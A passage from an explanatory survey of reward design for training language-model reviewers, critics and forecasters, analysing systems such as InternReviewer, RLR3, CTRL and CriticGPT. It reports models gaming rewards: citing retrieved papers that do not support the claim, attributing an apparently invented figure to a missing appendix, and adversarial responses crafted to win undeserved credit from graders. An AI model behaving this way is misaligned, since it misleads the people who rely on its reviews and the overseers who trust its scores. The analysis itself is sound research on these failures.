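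These values imply some odd priorities, since the penalty is 0.2 for a missing heading but 2 for a reference from outside the log. A review with no weaknesses section whose references all come from the log therefore scores 1.8 higher than an otherwise identical review that has every section but cites one paper from memory.

### One review scored by hand

Su and colleagues print one complete example. The paper under review proposes a faster way for language models to search through many possible reasoning steps. InternReviewer ran one search, which returned five papers, and then wrote a review of roughly 4,000 characters with a single citation. The programs would score it as follows:

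| Component | What the review contains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sections | All five headings | 1.0 |
| Length | About 4,000 characters | 0.5 |
| Search | One round | 1.0 |
| Citation match | Number 1 in the text, number 1 in the list | 1.0 |
| Search log | Title and identifier both in the log | 1.0 |
| Total | | 4.5 |

This is the maximum score from the five tests. The real score may have been slightly lower, because Su and colleagues also limit the number of references, typically to between two and five, but don't state the penalty for breaking that limit.

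The citation doesn't support the sentence before it, which praises the authors for identifying a bottleneck that nobody had properly addressed. The cited paper argues that language models can't plan reliably on their own and need external programs to check their plans. It isn't about the speed of tree search, and it could hardly show that nobody had worked on the problem. The reference also names the wrong first author, which the test can't detect because it compares only titles and identifiers.

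A program can check whether a cited paper exists and whether the agent retrieved it, but someone has to read both the paper and the claim to find out whether one supports the other. A citation can therefore pass the test without supporting its claim. In this case, none of the five search results was about speeding up tree search, but the limit on references gave the agent a reason to cite one of them anyway. The test can also reject a good citation, because citing a real, relevant paper that the agent remembers but its search did not return brings the same penalty as inventing one.

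The five tests also don't check statements about the manuscript. InternAdvocate's sample reply, written for the same paper, claims a 2.12-fold speed-up on a code-generation task and attributes it to an appendix. But Su and colleagues removed appendices from the manuscripts before the agents read them, and 2.12 is the headline figure in the paper's abstract. The claim may be invented, and it carries no penalty. They acknowledge that their agents occasionally misattribute claims and that further measures would be needed to catch this.

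### What the training changed

InternReviewer learned the simple rules almost at once. The base model already scored 1.49 out of 1.5 for sections and length, and the search score rose from 0.76 to its maximum of 1 within 100 training steps. The citation-match score rose from −0.93 to 0.82 over the same period and then settled just below 0.8. The search-log score improved much more slowly, from −0.82 to 0.86 over almost the whole run of about 800 steps.

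Once every rollout for a paper earns full marks for format, the format component of the reward no longer affects which rollouts training reinforces. Su and colleagues kept it anyway. Without it, a malformed review that did well on the other components could earn a high reward, and the policy might start breaking the format again.

They attribute the slow progress on the search-log test to the difficulty of learning which claims the retrieved papers can support. But the test never compares claims with papers, and the scoring rule offers a simpler explanation. A review passes only if all its references are in the log, so if it has three references, each with an independent 90% chance of being there, it has only a 73% chance of passing. A review with one bad reference also scores the same as a review with three, so training doesn't reward partial progress.

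If every review scored either +1 or −1, the averages imply that the share of reviews with fully logged references rose from about 9% to 93%. The same calculation gives about 27% for GPT-5.2, 17% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, none of which had trained on this reward. Su and colleagues call this measure "hallucination", but some reviews may have failed it because they cited real papers from memory or altered a title slightly, not because they invented papers.

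InternReviewer's total reward rose from about 0.05 to 3.97 during training. The two citation tests account for about 87% of that rise, and closer resemblance to human reviews accounts for about 7%. At the end of training, InternReviewer earned 4.15 of the 4.5 points available from programs and −0.18 from POLAR, the only component that depends on the substance of the review.

Human annotators also compared each system's reviews with human-written ones, and preferred InternReviewer's in 85% of comparisons, the untrained base model's in 80% and GPT-5.2's in 90%. Su and colleagues call the gain over the base model substantial, but neither their main text nor their appendix gives the number of comparisons. All ten win rates they report for reviews and replies are multiples of 5%, so each system was most likely compared 20 times. That would mean 17 wins for InternReviewer, 16 for the base model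 and 18 for GPT-5.2.

With 20 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 95% for InternReviewer and from about 58% to 92% for the base model, so the result can't show that the training improved the reviews. Detecting a true difference between 80% and 85% with reasonable reliability would take about 900 independent comparisons per system. InternAdvocate's lead over its base model, 80% to 70%, could also be due to chance. The results do support the claims that annotators preferred InternReviewer's reviews to the human ones and that InternReviewer did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which won 25%.

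A direct comparison was also inconclusive. When Su and colleagues had a language model choose between reviews from InternReviewer and the base model, InternReviewer's win rate varied from 25% to 60% across repeated trials and changes in the order of the reviews. They present this variation as a reason not to use such judges in the reward.

GPT-5.2's result also raises a doubt about the search rule. Its search score was −0.55, close to the −0.6 given for too many searches, so it almost always searched more than the rule allows. But the annotators liked its reviews at least as much as InternReviewer's.

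### Tying each point to the manuscript

*ProReviewer* addresses the gap that InternAdvocate's reply revealed in checking statements about the manuscript itself. The agent reads the paper one section at a time and keeps a log of claims, questions and notes, each with its own label. For example, it can log the introduction's claim that a method is robust across domains as one to verify, then update the entry after finding that the experiments cover only one domain. Every strength and weakness in the final review must cite at least one log entry, and a program rejects any point that cites none or cites an entry that doesn't exist.

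At each step the agent receives a validity reward of 0 if its action is sound and −1 if it has any of four faults:

- The output breaks the required format.
- It names an action or a section of the paper that doesn't exist.
- It refers to evidence that is not in the log.
- It tries to finish before reading all the main sections.

This penalty applies to the step that contains the fault. The other rewards, including the one for completeness, are given at the end and apply equally to every step. For one of them, called "grounding", a language model rather than a program scores how well the criticisms refer to concrete parts of the paper. This score makes up half of the quality reward.

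Reinforcement learning raised the share of reviews in the correct format from 29.2% after fine-tuning to 98.7%. The average evaluation score, which combines four qualities of the text with the accuracy of the rating, rose from 0.19 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among reviews in the correct format, the average rose from 0.43 to 0.58, which suggests that better compliance with the format accounts for about three fifths of the overall gain. A version with free-form reasoning in place of the log scored only 0.35, even though it followed the format 98.8% of the time.

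Two expert reviewers then audited 120 points from 30 of the agent's reviews. The cited log entries supported 98.3% of the points, but only 87.2% of those entries were faithful to the manuscript. Both conditions held for 84.2% of the points, so about one in six failed at least one check. In one case, the agent took a number from the wrong row of a results table. In another, it recorded an explanation that the manuscript never gave for a result.

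The difference between the two links makes sense because ProReviewer's agent writes both the log and the review, whereas InternReviewer's log contains what a search tool returned, which the policy can't alter. A program that checks ProReviewer's points against the log only tests whether they refer to the agent's own notes. If the notes are wrong, a correctly labelled point will repeat the error.

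### Rewarding the use of figures and outside context

Some evidence, such as a description of what a figure shows, is too loosely worded to check with a lookup. *REM-CTX* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2026) uses a small trained classifier instead. Its 8-billion-parameter policy receives the manuscript along with two texts written by language models, one describing the manuscript's figures and one assessing its novelty using related papers from a literature search.

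The classifier takes each sentence of the review and decides whether it concerns the additional text and whether it agrees with it. For each text, the reward is

$$\text{correspondence} = \frac{\text{relevant sentences that agree with the text}}{\text{all relevant sentences}}$$

or 0 if no sentence is relevant. This pushes the policy to mention the figures and the paper's novelty, but it doesn't reward saying much about them. A review with one safe sentence about a figure earns 1, while a review with five such sentences, one of which the classifier marks as conflicting, earns 0.8.

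The classifier is also much less reliable than a lookup. It was trained on labels assigned by a language model, and its F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.69 for figures and 0.66 for novelty. Even a perfect classifier would only measure agreement with the supplied text, so a reviewer loses reward for writing that the novelty assessment is wrong.

Taechoyotin and Acuna added the two correspondence rewards, with equal weight, to a format reward and nine scores for other qualities of the review. Criticism was the only one of the nine that fell during training, and it tended to fall as agreement with the novelty assessment rose. Praise also rose as criticism fell, so the novelty reward may not be the only cause.

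Their comparison of different versions gives the new rewards only partial support:

| Correspondence rewards included | Score for figures | Score for novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Figures only | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Novelty only | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Neither | 0.54 | 0.58 |

The results only partly support their conclusion that each reward achieves its aim. The figure score was highest with both rewards and lowest with neither, but the figure reward alone did slightly worse on figures than the novelty reward alone, and the novelty score was highest with neither. Differences this small, measured on 234 papers by an unreliable classifier, could easily be noise.

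### Choosing a check for each criterion

The systems so far fix in advance which features of a review a program will test. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) decide what a program will test separately for each criterion of every task. Their method, RLR3, comes from Huawei and trains models to answer questions about images. Each question has its own rubric with about three criteria, and each criterion has a tag that determines what scores it.

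If the criterion has a definite target, such as a number, a time or a position in the image, a language model extracts the value from the response and a program compares it with the target. Otherwise, a language model scores the response 0, 0.5 or 1 on that criterion. Programs checked about 61% of the criteria in the data that Yu and colleagues used to train this scoring model.

Yu and colleagues don't show the extractor the target, because it might copy the right answer instead of reporting what the response contains. They also withhold the image from both the extractor and the judge, because either might work out the answer itself and credit the response with it. Finally, they bar the rubric writer from treating a judgement as an extracted value. A criterion such as "the response correctly describes the man's hat" can't go to the program as true or false, because the model would then be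 making the decision and the program would only be copying it.

For a peer review, this approach would have a program check whether a cited paper is in the search log and a judge decide whether the paper supports the sentence that cites it. RLR3 also distinguishes essential criteria from additional ones and gives a response no reward if it fails any essential one. Under such a rule, InternReviewer's example would earn no reward if support for its claims were an essential criterion and the judge noticed the problem.

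Yu and colleagues compared RLR3 with ordinary RLVR, which rewards only the final answer, on three sets of training data. Average scores on 15 benchmarks were 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 with RLVR and 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 with RLR3. The model scored 73.5 before training. For each run, they reported the checkpoint that did best on those same benchmarks, which inflates the scores of both methods. The gains of 0.8 to 1.7 points reflect all of RLR3, including the additional criteria and the rules for combining them, and the effect of routing alone is unknown because they did not train a policy with only the routing removed.

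They did measure the effect of routing on the scoring model itself. They took 1,000 ordinary responses and built 1,000 faulty ones, of which 250 never gave a final answer, 250 were irrelevant, 250 were wrong but plausible, and 250 were adversarial, meaning that they were designed to win undeserved credit. The last three columns below show how often the scoring model gave credit that a response had not earned:

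| Setting | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Wrong but plausible | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Without the program check | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| With targets visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| With the image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |

Routing made no useful difference on ordinary responses, but it reduced undeserved credit by about a quarter for responses without a final answer and by about 15% for adversarial ones. Showing the targets did at least as much damage as removing the program. A test on ordinary responses alone would have missed these effects, even though training rewards a policy for finding responses that earn undeserved credit. Yu and colleagues also note that training can repeatedly reinforce even a rare error.

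In one example, the question is which component of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam. The response described "the main heat exchange vessel" at length but never named the boiler. The extractor found no answer, so the program gave 0, while a judge gave full credit because the description fit a boiler. In another example, the question is which of six books is cheapest. The judge also gave full credit to that response, which surrounded the prices with irrelevant calculus and never chose a book.

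The program's comparison is exact, but a language model extracts the value it compares. In the full method, adversarial responses still received undeserved credit on 21.4% of the criteria that a program checked, so a policy can exploit such a criterion if it can mislead the extractor. The rate was 13.7% for criteria that a judge scored, but the two groups contain different criteria, so the difference doesn't show that judges are safer.

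## Using later events and planted errors to check a judgement

A criticism can be wrong even if it has the right format, cites a real paper and quotes the manuscript accurately. The evidence needed to check it often lies outside the review. If a reviewer says that a program mishandles empty input, someone can fix the program and run it. If a reviewer doubts a result, another laboratory may try to reproduce it. A designer who planted an error in the material knows the answer before the review begins. A reward can use any of this evidence, as long as the designer considers what else could have produced it.

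### Rewarding a critique when the revision works

Programming is the clearest case because tests can check a revised program. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic with a method called CTRL. The critic receives a programming problem and an attempted solution, then writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict on whether the solution is correct. A second model, which is kept fixed during training, uses the critique to revise the solution. The critic's reward is 1 if the revised program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. Each GRPO group consists of several critiques of the same attempt.

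Both models started as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. Xie and colleagues first fine-tuned the critic on critiques that a model had written after seeing the test results. They then withheld the results and ran reinforcement learning. On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, one round of revision had these effects:

| Critic | Problems solved | Wrong solutions fixed | Correct solutions broken |
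|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | | |
| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Fine-tuned only | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| Untrained, but shown the test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |

Fine-tuning taught the critic to fix more wrong solutions but also to break more correct ones, so the share of all problems solved stayed the same. Reinforcement learning then raised that share by 3.4 percentage points, and almost two thirds of the gain came from breaking fewer correct solutions. The trained critic helped as much as an untrained one that could see the test results.

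The trained critic had mixed results with a stronger reviser. When GPT-4o wrote and revised the programs, the trained critic raised the pass rate on CodeContests from 20.61% to 23.03%. On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, GPT-4o did worse with the trained critic (33.39%) than with the untrained one (35.36%).

A passing revision doesn't prove that the critique was good, because a capable reviser may fix the program whatever the critique says. GRPO partly corrects for this by subtracting the group's mean reward, since every critique in a group goes to the same reviser and its ability raises that mean. But chance still affects which critique gets the higher reward. Suppose a revision succeeds 60% of the time after a useless critique and 80% of the time after a good one. With one revision each, the good critique gets a higher reward in 32% of cases, the useless one does in 12%,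 and they tie in the rest. Training still favours the good critique on average, but it sometimes reinforces the useless one instead, and the gap between them shrinks as the reviser gets better at fixing programs without help.

To test whether a critique helps, the reviser can also be made to try again without one. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran this control in *No More Stale Feedback*, using agents that shop on a simulated website and were trained together with a critic. Early, midway and late in training, a second attempt without a critique raised the score by 0.81, 0.59 and 0.23 points. With a critique, it rose by 6.54, 5.42 and 7.54 points. Extra attempts alone therefore explain little of the gain. But the critic was also given the official score and the scoring criteria, so it may have helped partly by passing on what the scorer rewarded. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a critic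 trained this way may learn the quirks of a flawed scorer instead of learning to give useful diagnoses.

Their reward for the critic depends on the improvement from the first score $s_o$ to the revised score $s_r$, both between 0 and 1:

$$r = \ln\left(\frac{1-s_o+0.1}{1-s_r+0.1}\right)$$

An improvement from 0.10 to 0.15 earns a reward of 0.05, while one from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29, which reflects how hard the last few points are to gain. Within a GRPO group, measuring improvement does nothing extra to stop the critic from taking credit for a good first attempt, because all the critiques address the same attempt and subtracting the mean already removes its score.

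When the first answer is already right, the critic only has to avoid prompting a change that makes it wrong. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Critique-RL* that this distorts what the critic learns. When they rewarded critics for correct revised answers to mathematics problems, the critics became too cautious and tended to leave wrong answers unchanged. When they gave a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer and 0.2 for preserving a right one, the critics became too aggressive and led the reviser to abandon right answers. In both cases, the critics got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

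Their remedy first rewards the critic for correctly judging whether the original answer is right, which can be checked without a reviser. The second stage of training adds a reward for the revised answer and keeps the first reward at a weight of 0.2. On the MATH problems, a 7-billion-parameter critic trained this way judged 85.20% of answers correctly, compared with 71.42% for one trained with CTRL. Accuracy after revision was 58.40%, compared with 53.86% with CTRL and 45.74% with no critic. *RefCritic* (2025) also trains the critic's verdicts before adding a reward for revisions, partly because the first stage takes less compute.

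The same ambiguity arises when a model revises its answer after criticism. *ReCrit* (2026) points out that rewarding only final correctness gives equal credit to an answer that was right from the start and one that the model corrected. It also makes no distinction between failing a problem that was too hard and abandoning a right answer under pressure. *ReCrit* therefore rewards the change between the model's answers before and after a comment, which is randomly chosen to be opposing, neutral or supportive.

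A peer review rarely offers such a test. A program can check a correction to a paper's code, but if a reviewer asks for a clearer argument or a fairer comparison, someone still has to judge whether the new version is better.

### Planting errors for a critic to find

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, looked for a method that could extend to long, open-ended work without a known right answer. Their critic, OpenAI's CriticGPT, reviews code written by ChatGPT. For most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one as if they had caught it in a code review. They also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

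The same contractors then rated four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one based on their own description of the bug. A reward model learned to predict their overall ratings, and PPO trained the critic using those predictions as the reward. The planted bug gives raters a known error to check critiques against. Without it, they would have to decide whether obscure claims about unfamiliar code are true. Raters agreed more with one another when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained without altered code did much worse in automated tests, on both planted and natural bugs.

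CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. Raters preferred its critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs and 63% of the time on code with natural bugs. The gap may reflect the difference between planted and natural bugs, but a contractor had already found the natural bugs used in the test, so they were probably easier for people to spot.

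McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. Still, most of this data did not involve code, which suggests that the training was useful beyond the kind of bug that contractors planted.

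A planted error can show that a critic missed something, but not whether its other complaints are correct. If the reward depended only on finding the planted error, the critic could add complaints without being penalised for false ones. With a 5% chance of success per guess, 20 independent guesses would find the error 64% of the time. CriticGPT's training discouraged this because the raters' instructions favoured accurate and concise critiques. McAleese and colleagues still found that critiques with more claims caught more bugs, and that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. They could adjust the number of points the critic raised to trade real bugs caught against bugs invented, but they did not know which balance was best.

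The original code may contain bugs of its own, so counting every complaint about anything other than the planted error as false would not solve the problem. A fairer test would give the critic both the original and the altered version. An objection that it raises to both can't be a response to the planted error, so it would earn no credit.

Planted errors may differ from natural ones more in scientific papers than in code. A designer can easily change a sample size in the methods section or reverse the direction of an effect, but such an edit often contradicts another part of the paper, and a critic can find the contradiction without understanding the study. A natural error, such as a badly chosen control group, may leave the paper entirely consistent. Edits may also leave traces in the writing. When McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell altered code from unaltered code, small models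 struggled, but performance improved steadily with size. A capable policy could therefore learn to look for signs of tampering.

### Scoring forecasts after the event

A reviewer who doubts a result could state a probability that it will fail to replicate, and a program could score that probability once the outcome is known. The program can use the Brier score, as in the earlier discussion of ratings, where it was applied to judges' predictions. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.8, the penalty is $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ if the event happens and $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$ if it doesn't. The reward is the negative of the penalty.

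If 80% of such events happen, a forecast of 0.8 has the lowest average penalty. But an uninformed forecast of 0.5 always has a penalty of 0.25, which is lower than the penalty for 0.8 in the 20% of cases where the event doesn't happen. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that outcome rewards are also sparse and delayed, and that you can only tell whether a probability of 0.7 was well chosen from a large collection of forecasts.

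Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The model received a question and news headlines from before a chosen date, and its reward was the negative Brier score. The average penalties on 1,265 later questions were as follows:

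| Forecaster | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.250 |
| Model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 |

The trained model beat o1, a much larger reasoning model from 2024, but was still far behind the market. Combining seven forecasts probably also helped it beat o1. A single forecast from a version trained with modified GRPO scored 0.192, and its lead over o1 was not statistically significant.

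The modification matters because standard GRPO can undo the honesty that the Brier score is meant to reward. Take an event with a true probability of 0.9 and a group of two rollouts, one forecasting 0.9 and the other 1.0. The modified version subtracts the group's mean reward but skips the division by the standard deviation. The advantages of the overconfident forecast are then:

| Outcome | Probability | Reward for 0.9 | Reward for 1.0 | Advantage of 1.0, mean subtracted | Advantage of 1.0, standard GRPO |
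|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.9 | −0.01 | 0 | +0.005 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.1 | −0.81 | −1 | −0.095 | −1 |
| Average | | | | −0.005 | +0.8 |

When only the mean is subtracted, the rare large losses outweigh the frequent small gains, so training discourages claims of certainty. Dividing by the standard deviation as well makes every win and loss the same size, so training favours the forecast that wins more often. Turtel and colleagues saw this with standard GRPO, where 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, although some of the model's answers became gibberish or switched between English and Chinese.

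*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to questions with more than two possible outcomes. For these questions, the division can also make forecasts too cautious or shift probability from one outcome to another. In the paper's experiments, it made forecasts overconfident but barely changed how often the model favoured the right outcome, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

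Their agent searches for its own evidence and forecasts the same event on several dates before the outcome is known. Training on 1,028 events reduced its average Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on 230 later events and raised its accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. These scores sum the squared errors for all possible outcomes, so they can't be compared directly with the yes-or-no scores above. A forecast that gives every outcome the same probability would score 0.771.

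Ye and colleagues also tested how much of the improvement came from finding better evidence and how much from using it better. They had several models forecast from the articles the agent found before training and from those it found after. The articles found after training improved the scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. When both versions of the agent read the same articles, the trained one scored better by about 0.06, so most of the improvement came from turning evidence into probabilities. The trained version was still better by 0.035 with no articles, so part of the gain did not depend on reading them.

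A model that seems to forecast an old event may be remembering the outcome from its original training. Ye and colleagues avoided this by training only on events that came after the model's release. Search results can also reveal the answer if an article carries the wrong date. Turtel and colleagues had another model look for such articles and dropped the affected questions from their test. They also showed each training question only once, because the model memorised the outcomes on repeated passes. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains on questions about events that have not happened yet and scores the forecasts as the outcomes become known.

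A reward for forecasting replication would also be limited because it would depend on the reviewer's probability without directly assessing the reviewer's reasons. If studies with small samples often fail to replicate, a policy could score well by checking the sample size and ignoring the rest of the paper.

### Rebuttals, acceptance decisions and citations

Authors' replies provide evidence about individual comments much sooner than replication does. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RbtAct*, matched 75,542 reviewer comments on ICLR 2024 papers with the parts of the rebuttals that answered them. GPT-5 then sorted the replies into five categories, ranked by how much the authors did:

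1. They made a concrete revision.
2. They gave a specific plan for one.
3. They made a vague promise.
4. They defended the paper without changing it.
5. They deflected or reframed the point.

The labels matched those of human annotators 89% of the time. Wu and colleagues then paired comments on the same paper and the same topic, such as its experiments or its writing, and preferred the one that had led to more action. They used the resulting 21,822 pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred comment more probable relative to the other. Unlike the methods described so far, DPO doesn't sample new rollouts or score them during training, so the policy learns only from comments that human reviewers had already written.

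The resulting 8-billion-parameter model takes a paper and a topic and writes one comment. Human experts rated its comments 3.46 out of 5 on average for how actionable they were, the highest score among the systems tested, which included GPT-5-chat. Its comments were about as relevant and well grounded in the paper as those of the other systems.

A revision shows that the authors could act on a comment, but the comment may still be unimportant or wrong. Suppose one reviewer asks for another baseline and a second argues that the experiment can't support the paper's main claim. The authors can run the baseline within the rebuttal period, but they can only defend the design. The training pair then favours the first comment, even if the second identifies a fatal flaw. Authors also want their papers accepted, so they may make a pointless change to please a reviewer. Pairing comments by topic prevents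 a note about grammar from being compared with one about experiments, but it doesn't solve either problem. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use rebuttals to build scoring criteria in *ActReview*, and they note that a rebuttal shows one plausible way to revise a paper and that other ways may be just as good.

Acceptance decisions are easy to collect but are weaker evidence of a review's quality. They cover the whole paper, so they can't show which objection mattered, and the NeurIPS experiments showed how noisy they are. They also aren't independent evidence that the reviewers were right, because the reviews helped produce them. A model would therefore predict the decisions better if it had the same biases as the reviewers.

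Citations come from a much larger group of readers. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a judge on pairs of titles and abstracts to predict which paper received relatively more citations. The judge's predictions then serve as the reward for a second model that proposes research ideas. These ideas have no citations to check the predictions against, so the second model can learn to exploit the judge's errors.

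Even a perfect prediction of citations would be an uncertain guide to quality. Older papers have had more time to collect citations, and some fields cite more than others. A designer can reduce both effects by comparing papers from the same field and year. It is harder to correct for famous authors, a fashionable topic or the visibility that comes with acceptance at a leading conference. Researchers also cite papers to criticise them. Cortes and Lawrence found no significant relation between citations and reviewers' scores for the accepted NeurIPS papers of 2014, so a policy rewarded for predicting both may have to meet two different standards.

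Citation counts also hide disagreement about what makes research worthwhile. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) finds that individual researchers' preferences can differ substantially from the wider population's. A reward based on community response would train a policy to favour work that many people use, and could penalise a reviewer who recognised the value of an unpopular idea.

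## Comparing the output with a reference

Few free-form outputs can be checked against a later event or a planted error. A reference written by a person or a stronger model is usually easier to get, and the designer can reward the policy for coming close to it. An exact match is enough if the reference is a number such as 12, but if it is a paragraph, the designer has to decide what counts as close.

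### Counting shared words

The most literal answer is to count the words that two texts share. BLEU, which began as a measure of machine translation, looks at runs of one to four consecutive words. If $p_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word runs that also occur in the reference, $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ is the length of the reference, then

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\ e^{1-r/c}\right)\cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

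The first factor penalises outputs shorter than the reference, which could otherwise score well with a few safe words. ROUGE works in the opposite direction, counting how much of the reference appears in the output. METEOR, which the reviewing system REMOR includes in its reward, also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches.

Suppose the reference is "The experiments do not support the main claim."

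| Output | BLEU | ROUGE (single words) |
|---|---|---|
| "The experiments do support the main claim." | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| "The evidence is too weak for the paper's central conclusion." | 0 | 0.25 |

The contradiction scores far higher because it contains all but one of the reference's words, while the paraphrase shares only two uses of "the" with the reference.

Despite this evidence against BLEU as a reward, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that it matches users' preferences almost as often as a trained reward model. They tested it on 889 prompts for which users of a public chatbot site had chosen between two responses. BLEU, computed against five model-written references, picked the users' choice 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1% for always picking the longer response. Two real responses to the same prompt seldom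 differ by a single "not". They are more likely to differ in a fact or a format, which affects how many words they share with the references. For example, when a user asked for the world population in 2000 in two languages, the response with the right figure, 6.1 billion, scored 0.18 and the one with a wrong figure scored 0.10.

The quality of the reference matters a lot. With a single reference from a very small model, agreement fell to 60.9%, worse than always picking the longer response. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look quite different.

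Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO, on 5,000 prompts that mostly involved writing. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6, compared with 45.9 for training with the reward model and 40.0 for SFT on the same references. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* found that BLEU did worse than SFT with the same base model, scoring 31.6 against 36.3 for SFT and 37.3 for a reward model. The experiments used different benchmarks, and Chang and colleagues trained only on prompts where the base model's BLEU was lowest. Their references were a mixture of human and model writing, while those in the other experiment all came from GPT-4o-mini, which may have made SFT more effective there. BLEU can evidently work as a reward, but I would test it on a new task before relying on it.

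### Asking a model whether two answers match

A language model can read the output and the reference answer and decide whether they mean the same thing, as the verifiers from Cheng and colleagues and from ByteDance do. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested how far this approach extends beyond mathematics. They used 773,000 school mathematics questions and 638,000 college exam questions from at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and economics. A rule could check the answers to 60.3% of the mathematics questions and 45.4% of the college questions.

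The verifier receives the question, the last line of the response and the reference, and outputs 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch. The reward can be this verdict or a soft score based on the verifier's confidence. If the verifier outputs 1 with probability 0.8, the soft reward is 0.8, and if it outputs 0 with probability 0.7, the soft reward is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model served as the first verifier. Su and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on 160,000 of its verdicts. The answers behind those verdicts came from a policy that was itself in training, so the small verifier learned from the kind of untidy output it would later have to mark. With REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO, the policies reached these accuracies:

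| Reward | School mathematics | College subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 43.4% | 15.0% |
| Word overlap | 41.7% | 20.3% |
| Rule: does the response contain the reference? | 57.2% | 24.2% |
| 7B verifier, verdict only | 62.5% | 27.3% |
| 7B verifier, soft score | 62.2% | 31.2% |

The word-overlap reward divides the number of distinct words the two texts share by the total number of distinct words across both. It left the policy worse at mathematics than before training, probably because extra words lower a correct answer's score. The soft score helped on the college questions, where matches are harder to judge, but its advantage depended on the training algorithm. It was 3.9 points with REINFORCE and 1.9 with a variant called RLOO, but there was no advantage with REINFORCE++.

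As the number of training questions grew from 20,000 to 100,000, accuracy on the college subjects fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule and rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the verifier.

However, the 72-billion-parameter model used to train the verifier also graded the test answers. A policy that learned to exploit a weakness shared by both models would score higher than it should. The larger model's grades closely matched GPT-4o's, which makes a serious error less likely, but models from different companies can also share weaknesses.

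A verifier of this kind suits questions whose correct answers all have the same content. Two good reviews of the same manuscript are almost never equivalent, so a verifier that required equivalence would give nearly every review a 0.

### The policy's own probability of the reference

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, dispense with the verifier. In their method, VeriFree, the policy reads a prompt $x$ and writes its reasoning $z$. The training program then attaches the reference $y^*$ and computes how probable the policy finds it:

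$$R = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

Suppose that only an exact match counts as correct and that, after a given piece of reasoning, the policy has a 30% chance of writing the reference answer. If a program checks a sampled answer, the reward is 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.3 on average. VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. The average reward is the same, but sampling the answer no longer adds noise.

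The update makes reasoning with a high reward more probable. It also trains the policy to write the reference answer after the reasoning, with a weight equal to the reward. Zhou and colleagues give the example of reasoning that ends in "a total of 7 apples" when the reference is 6. Some related methods would still train the policy to write 6, which teaches it to ignore its own reasoning, but VeriFree gives this example very little weight.

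On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, VeriFree raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 33.3% to 46.9%, and training with a verifier raised it to 47.0%. Because VeriFree's reward is equivalent to exact matching, it can be too low when an answer has several correct forms. If the policy writes "8/5" half the time and "1.6" the other half, perfect reasoning earns only 0.5. Sound reasoning still usually earns more than unsound reasoning, which may be why one accepted form was enough in practice.

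A long reference causes much greater trouble, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If the policy gives every token a probability of 0.7, the possible rewards are:

| Length of reference | Probability | Log-probability | Mean token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 0.34 | −1.1 | 0.7 |
| 20 tokens | 0.0008 | −7.1 | 0.7 |
| 200 tokens | $10^{-31}$ | −71.3 | 0.7 |

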